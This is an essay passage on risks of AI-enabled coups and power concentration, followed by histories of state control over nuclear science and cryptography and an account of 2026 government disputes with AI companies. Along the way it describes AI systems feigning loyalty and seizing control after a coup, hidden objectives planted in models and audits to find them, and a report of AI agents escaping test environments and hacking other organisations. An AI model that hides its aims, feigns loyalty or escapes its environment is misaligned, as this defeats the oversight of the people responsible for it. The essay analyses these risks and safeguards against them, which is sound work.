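In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent. The author says these are largely gut estimates, and the total could easily be several times too high or too low. The ranking of heads of government above company leaders is more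 believable, because only a government starts with both the army and the power to shut a company down.

The two largest risks on nonplus's list are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. In such an alliance, the leader and the company each supply what the other lacks, and neither has a reason to stop the other.

### What could stop a coup

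Armies change slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that a few insiders will use AI to seize a state soon. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as a US Army company commander. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and hardly any of it could have been disabled over the internet. The American armed forces have more than two million troops, and people operate most of their equipment. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow a government, but human plotters would face the same obstacles.

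Forethought replies that competition between states could force armies to automate quickly, and that plotters need only part of an army. Plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening. But this still leaves Singh's coordination problem, because if robots make up 5 per cent of an army, the human soldiers in the other 95 per cent still have to decide whether to resist.

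Robots might, however, change whether officers resist a coup. The Soviet plotters of 1991 lost their nerve because they expected their soldiers to disobey. Plotters with robots would not have that worry, and everyone else would know it. An officer facing a force that will certainly follow orders may expect it to win and decide not to resist. Partial automation could therefore be dangerous well before robots could defeat the rest of the army.

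Rival companies are another obstacle. As long as several have similar models, they can examine one another's systems for hidden loyalties and help the government defend itself. Forethought fears that rising costs, a government-run project or faster AI research could leave one developer far ahead. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, once AI research is fully automated, better software alone will bring three years' progress in four months. A rival four months behind could then do little to inspect the leader's systems. The leading companies have so far kept pace with one another, so this check still exists.

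Employees may report a plot, and today some almost certainly would, but the authors argue that with automation fewer employees would know about it. A chief executive who needed the help of 100 engineers in 2026 might later need only two and a large number of AI systems.

AI systems could also refuse to help plotters, or report them. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, whereas a hundred human conspirators each have their own conscience. If the model reliably refuses, so will its copies, but if someone finds a way round its training, perhaps none of them will object. According to Forethought, employees at AI companies already have access to versions with few safety restrictions, so an insider might not need a workaround.

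The AI might also have aims of its own. Plotters who relied on it would have removed the people who could have helped them control it, so a successful coup could end with the AI in charge. Gunitsky retells a story by Stanisław Lem about a robot king who extends himself throughout his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his own dreams conspire against him. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but plotters would get no warning if the AI were only pretending to be loyal.

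### Safeguards

Forethought wants AI developers and governments to have safeguards in place before AI can help plotters much. Many of these safeguards would keep a coup dependent on several people's cooperation. Forethought recommends that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the army buy its systems from several developers that do not rely on the same underlying AI. It also wants autonomous weapons to have a simple off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

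An AI company should put different teams in charge of different stages of development and have several people review the code. It could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and regularly check that nobody has altered the weights. It should log what senior executives ask the models to do, because executives are the insiders best placed to evade the rules.

Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only team that could question the model but not examine its weights or training data. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors get full access. But people hid that objective, and a superhuman AI might hide one much better.

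Rules requiring AI to obey the law are harder to write than they look. Most coups are illegal, but a clever leader may find a legal pretext, and an army won't want weapons that need every order justified. Designers could tell the AI to follow a committee's interpretation of the law, but that could let the committee stage a coup itself.

Some safeguards also make other dangers worse. Sharing a powerful hacking model with more people makes it harder for one group to dominate, but raises the chance that a criminal or a foreign spy gets it. Government supervision would restrain a company while giving a head of state more control over the best AI. Forethought therefore wants to involve legislators from all major parties, courts and independent auditors, and advises against merging the leading projects into one unless other risks make it necessary.

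A determined leader could abolish many of these rules. The authors reply that abolishing some of them would require the consent of other powerful people, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if success looked easy. They also hope that leaders will support restrictions now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This hope is reasonable, but there is little time to act on it, because the people most likely to benefit from a coup will recognise their advantage as it grows.

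Current American policy falls well short of the proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. The signatories are among the people Forethought's safeguards are meant to restrain.

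### What a coup would do to the balance of power

In most countries a coup changes who governs without making the state much stronger or weaker abroad. A coup in the leading AI state could matter far more, because the new rulers would inherit its models, data centres and nuclear weapons without having to develop them. Forethought warns that if the state's lead in AI were large enough, they could then dominate the rest of the world.

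Keeping the lead would be harder. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands might refuse to supply a regime that had seized power illegally. The country would slowly fall behind any rival that could still buy new chips. Skilled people might also leave, as many physicists left Nazi Germany. A regime whose AI could already do its scientists' work would lose much less when they left, and it would also be the most able to take power without their help.

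Other states would have to guess who controlled the nuclear weapons and what the new rulers wanted. Rivals find it hard to believe even an elected government's promise not to use its AI against them. A ruler who no longer needed the consent of soldiers, officials or voters would find it harder still to reassure them, so a rival might attack before the regime had secured its position.

A failed attempt could also change the balance of power. The Soviet plotters of 1991 wanted to hold their country together, but their defeat hastened its collapse. Four months later, the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving thousands of its nuclear weapons in four new states.

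## Who ends up in control, the experts or the state?

States usually take control of a technology once they believe their security depends on it. The United States and the Soviet Union took complete control of nuclear weapons, and the physicists who had made the weapons possible had little say in how governments used them. Cryptography, the science of secret codes, turned out differently because the American government could not stop academics from publishing their discoveries. AI companies in 2026 fall between the two. They own their models and set many of the terms of use, but a government can block their sales, exports and new releases.

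### How governments took over nuclear science

The US Army planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher thought military discipline would ruin the research. Bacher agreed to come, but wrote that his letter of acceptance would become his resignation the day the laboratory came under military command. The army backed down, and the University of California employed the scientists. Because they were hard to replace, the scientists could bargain over how they worked, even in wartime, but they gained no say over what the bomb was for.

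General Groves kept control mainly through compartmentalisation, a rule that people should know only what their own jobs required. Young women at Oak Ridge adjusted dials on machines without knowing they were separating uranium. Los Alamos was a partial exception, since Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss the whole design. Army agents followed Oppenheimer and tapped his telephone. In 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to lock up Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but the secretary of war would not sign it. Compartmentalisation did not keep out Soviet spies, but it left very few people able to question the project as a whole.

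In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington to lobby against it, and they won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. This was probably the scientists' greatest political success, but the state kept control of the bomb. The act gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly every plant that could make it.

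The same act made all information about designing atomic weapons or producing fissile material secret unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this doctrine. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which a journalist had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information.

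Oppenheimer lost his influence when he disagreed with the government. In 1949 the scientific committee he chaired advised unanimously against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman ordered one three months later. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing of almost four weeks, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one. He had no official command, and losing his clearance ended his role because he could no longer read the documents or attend the meetings. The energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died.

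The Soviet Union housed its weapons scientists in closed cities, fenced towns that were left off public maps and required a permit to enter. Prisoners did much of the building, while the scientists had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. Kapitsa lost his institute and spent years working at his country house.

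Soviet physicists had some power to protect their own subject. In 1949 the authorities cancelled a conference meant to denounce modern physics as un-Marxist, reportedly after Kurchatov warned Beria that there could be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. But this power did not extend to policy. After a hydrogen bomb test in 1955, Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, proposed a toast that such weapons should never explode over cities. A marshal replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov understood to mean that scientists should make the weapon and let others decide how to use it.

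Both countries also took experts from Germany. Von Braun and his colleagues surrendered to the Americans in 1945, and the US Army moved more than a hundred of them to Texas under Operation Paperclip. This programme recruited about 1,600 German specialists and overlooked many of their Nazi records, including von Braun's membership of the SS. The Soviets removed more than 2,000 specialists, most of them in a single operation in October 1946. They kept the rocket engineers apart from the main Soviet programme, learned what the Germans knew, and then sent them home.

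Von Braun became famous in the United States but still could not choose his own projects. In 1955 the government picked a navy rocket over his to launch the first American satellite. He got his chance only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

### Why the physicists' political plans failed

Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note that rejected the idea and called for an inquiry into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

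Szilard tried twice in 1945 to influence government policy on the bomb. In May he visited James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, so its delivery depended on Groves, the general most determined to use the bomb, and Groves's office held it until 1 August.

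Truman might not have been persuaded even if he had read it, because the scientists disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that month, 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 46 per cent favoured a vaguer option, a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Only 13 per cent opposed both military use and a demonstration to the Japanese on American soil.

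Szilard lost influence between 1939 and 1945 because the government no longer needed his cooperation. In 1939 he was offering Roosevelt something that only physicists could explain or build. By the summer of 1945 the bomb was nearly finished, and the government could ignore his advice with little consequence. Experts seem to have the most influence before their technology works, when they also know the least about how governments will use it.

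The most ambitious attempt at international control came in 1946, when a report largely shaped by Oppenheimer proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have theirs and would have many months' warning before it could build a bomb. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

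The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying all bombs first and adding controls later. That would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb in secret. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet leaders to admit foreign inspectors and stop their own work while the Americans still had bombs. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it could not go further without Soviet agreement. Stalin would probably have rejected any plan with real inspections, so better diplomacy might not have saved Baruch's.

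### How public-key cryptography escaped

Public-key cryptography is the best counterexample, because its inventors needed neither uranium nor a large budget. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, realised that this might be unnecessary. A receiver could publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different one for decoding them. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973.

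It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, anyone can calculate

4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33.

The sender transmits 31. The receiver's private number is 7, chosen because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The receiver calculates 31⁷ and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Finding the 7 requires knowing the two primes, 3 and 11. They are easy to find from 33, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to recover primes with hundreds of digits from their product.

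GCHQ did not use the idea and kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the principle in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Britain's lead of about four to six years brought it almost no benefit. The academics' version later protected online shopping and banking worldwide.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, could not contain this research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was acting privately, warned a professional society in a letter that publishing work on cryptography might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman but worried about his students, so he presented their papers at a conference that October while they stood beside him. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the government imposed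 secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications but withdrew them within months after public protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, suggested that cryptography might need a law like the one covering nuclear information. Congress never passed one, and the agency settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication. The agency had more success with standards and exports. It helped keep the key of the official American cipher of the 1970s down to 56 bits, short enough for a machine costing under $250,000 to break in 1998, and export rules kept strong encryption out of many products until about 2000.

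The government could control the bomb because it controlled the uranium and the few vast plants, and weapons designers had nowhere else to work. Cryptography was harder to control because a mathematician needed only paper and some time on a computer, could work at any university, and soon had banks and software companies as customers. Like the bomb, frontier AI needs scarce equipment, but it also has customers everywhere, as cryptography does.

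### The NSA and the AI companies

In late 2026 the NSA faced a similar problem with AI. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name any affected method or describe any immediate threat to the public.

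Official warnings were less consistent. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

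The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. It adds that Google had made some progress too, and that officials feared China might steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and denied slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

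The companies do not mention a pause in their statement. They reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and restricted access to the findings, and they will not publish their methods. But they defend the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, since a third could do the same. Such a secret may still last longer than one did in the 1970s, because very few organisations have models this capable.

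If the reports are right, the request would also have given the NSA an advantage over everyone else. The agency breaks codes, so it can exploit unpublished weaknesses, but it also has a duty to fix them. Keeping the work in a small team that it oversaw would have let the NSA decide whether exploiting or fixing them took priority.

VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name his sources or the models. If his report is accurate, the United States already has something like a licensing system that outsiders can't inspect or challenge.

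### Starlink in Ukraine

A company can also keep control of a system that an army depends on. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked for Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and it began working there within hours. By 2023 Ukraine had more than 40,000 terminals, and its army used them to direct artillery and drones.

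In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to the area around Crimea so that drone boats could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this to say that Musk had refused to switch it on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

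Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, none of whom could have withheld the bomb from a target, Musk could withhold Starlink because SpaceX owned and operated the satellites, Ukraine had no substitute, and the company was outside Ukraine's jurisdiction. The US government had more options and chose the simplest one. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave it a say over the terms.

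AI companies could have the same kind of power over foreign governments. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that they could cut weaker states off from models or computing during a dispute over taxes or regulation. A country that runs its ministries on a foreign company's AI also depends on the company's home government, which can order the company to stop providing it.

### How governments dealt with AI companies in 2026

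The American government had far more power over Anthropic than Ukraine had over SpaceX, and still did not get the contract it wanted. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Segal notes that American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time.

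Courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse expects the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

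The dissent is more convincing about the normal meaning of "risk", since a supplier that openly states its limits is not sabotaging anyone. But an army can reasonably want to avoid depending on software whose maker may object to its orders, as Ukraine found with Starlink. So far, Anthropic has kept its terms and lost a customer. This protects the company's principles more than it restrains the armed forces, which can buy from a competitor with fewer objections.

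The White House took a gentler approach in September. On the 29th, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, signed a "morally binding" accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps, such as internal controls, or had promised to. The accord's text allows that turning the steps into law may make sense later, but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

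The government has more power over the companies than this voluntary accord suggests. In June the administration had made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, and the NSA was reportedly holding back other models. The companies have few formal duties towards the American state, and little protection from it.

The European Union has published rules for AI but has no leading developer at home to apply them to. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission investigate the makers of general-purpose models, fine them up to 3 per cent of yearly sales and restrict their products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The companies' AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations, including the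 model-hosting company Hugging Face. The act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a fine of 3 per cent of a year's sales would be about $2 billion, or six weeks of its spending on compute and infrastructure early in the year. That would hurt the company but would not change who runs it. Losing the European market would hurt it much more, but would also cut Europeans off from its models.

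China's government is trying to keep its companies' technology in China. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Most of the other technologies would need a licence. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that comments closed on 15 November and that a final version will follow.

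Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls China's technology companies, and he considers the stability of that relationship an advantage over the United States. But this control can also discourage criticism. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them, and other entrepreneurs could see the danger of speaking up. If people are afraid to contradict the government, it may learn about problems in its AI programme too late.

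### What the remedies would do to power

People who worry about the power of AI companies have proposed several remedies, each of which would take some power from the developers and give most of it to somebody else.

| Proposal | What developers would lose | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation or a state-run project | Ownership, command of the models, or both | The head of government and the officials in charge |
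| Licensing and outside testing | Freedom to train or release a model without permission | The licensing agency, the testers and large companies that can afford to comply |
| A wait before AI helps to build better AI | Weeks or months of faster research | Close competitors and developers the law does not reach |
| Compulsory sale of models used internally | Exclusive use of their best models | The customers with the most money and compute |
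| International limits | Freedom to build beyond an agreed level | Inspectors, the states already ahead and anyone who cheats undetected |

#### Nationalisation

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies about taking stakes or sharing profits.

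Anthropic's largest investors hold shares without votes, and a government that held half the shares on the same terms would receive a lot of money but no control. A state-run project would instead give it full control. That would make theft harder and put elected officials in charge, but it would also give a head of state, who already commands an army, the best AI in the country, so plotters inside the government would no longer need an ally in an AI company.

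The policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes all of these ideas in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets show which ideas work because many firms try different things and most fail. Government owners would have to pick companies and technical approaches in advance, and he expects politics to drive their choices. He also sees a danger to free speech, because AI systems handle so much information. Thierer regards profit-sharing "partnerships" as a softer form of the same mistake, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

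Thierer's argument is strong for ordinary products. If one agency had run all AI research in 2015, it might well have backed the wrong methods. The argument is weaker for a project with a single, clearly defined goal, such as the atomic bomb, for which the government tried four ways of producing bomb material at once. Competition is also a safeguard only while it lasts. If faster research put one company far ahead, leaving the matter to the market would leave that company in control.

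#### Licensing, testing and a waiting period

Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. The most detailed recent plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under this plan, the government could block dangerous training, but Amodei does not want a general pause. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), people outside Anthropic responded coolly to the proposals.

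One reason to be suspicious of such rules is that they cost large companies proportionally less. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and staff in the first half of 2026, but a fifth of the budget of a competitor with $100 million. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem. The agency's own power is harder to limit, because an official who can refuse a licence for safety reasons can also refuse one to punish a critic. The dispute over the supply-chain label suggests this concern is realistic. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but the NSA's reported reviews have neither.

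Amodei also proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported by Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If a generation of models takes *g* days to develop and the wait is *w* days, progress runs at

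*g* ÷ (*g* + *w*)

of its former speed, assuming that no work on the next generation happens during the wait.

| Time to develop a generation | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 96 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Three months | 87 per cent | 55 per cent |
| One month | 68 per cent | 29 per cent |
| One week | 33 per cent | 9 per cent |

The rule would therefore have little effect at an ordinary pace of development but a large one in an intelligence explosion, when people would most need time to check what they had built. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. But the wait would restrain only the developers who observe it. A 75-day wait for each of four generations would delay a leading American company by up to 300 days, which is more than its present lead over Chinese developers. China's shortage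 of advanced chips might stop it from using all of that time, but an American law would still shift some power to China.

#### Compulsory sale

Cotra would require AI companies to sell any model that they use internally, which would prevent a company from building a private AI workforce far better than anything available to the government or its competitors. A second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that companies follow both rules. Cotra also considered trying to keep several companies at a similar level, but a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety.

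The sale rule would work badly for dangerous models. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to selected organisations. Under Cotra's rule, criminals might have been able to buy it in February. A company could also technically comply by setting a price that only a few governments and banks could afford. The rule would therefore need exceptions and price controls, and whoever set them would have much of the power that the rule was supposed to spread.

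It would work well with Amodei's wait. If a company had to put a safe model on sale at the start of the 75 days, outsiders could use and examine the model before the company started using it to improve AI.

#### International restraint

In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among thousands of people who called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A treaty would be easier to verify than an agreement to limit cryptography, because frontier AI needs large data centres and chips that inspectors could count, and very few suppliers make the chips. Software improvements would gradually undermine such a treaty by letting people do more with fewer chips.

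It would also face Baruch's problem, since the leader would have to accept limits before it could be sure others were keeping to them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to go much further. "We're leading," he told reporters. "Why would I want to do anything?"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear treaty that eventually succeeded, recognised the five states that had already tested a bomb as nuclear powers, without abolishing their weapons. The other members promised not to build their own and accepted inspections. The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared, but it also made an unequal distribution of power official. A freeze on AI would have a similar effect. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI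 computing power in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, so a limit set at existing levels would leave every other country to share the remaining 10 per cent.
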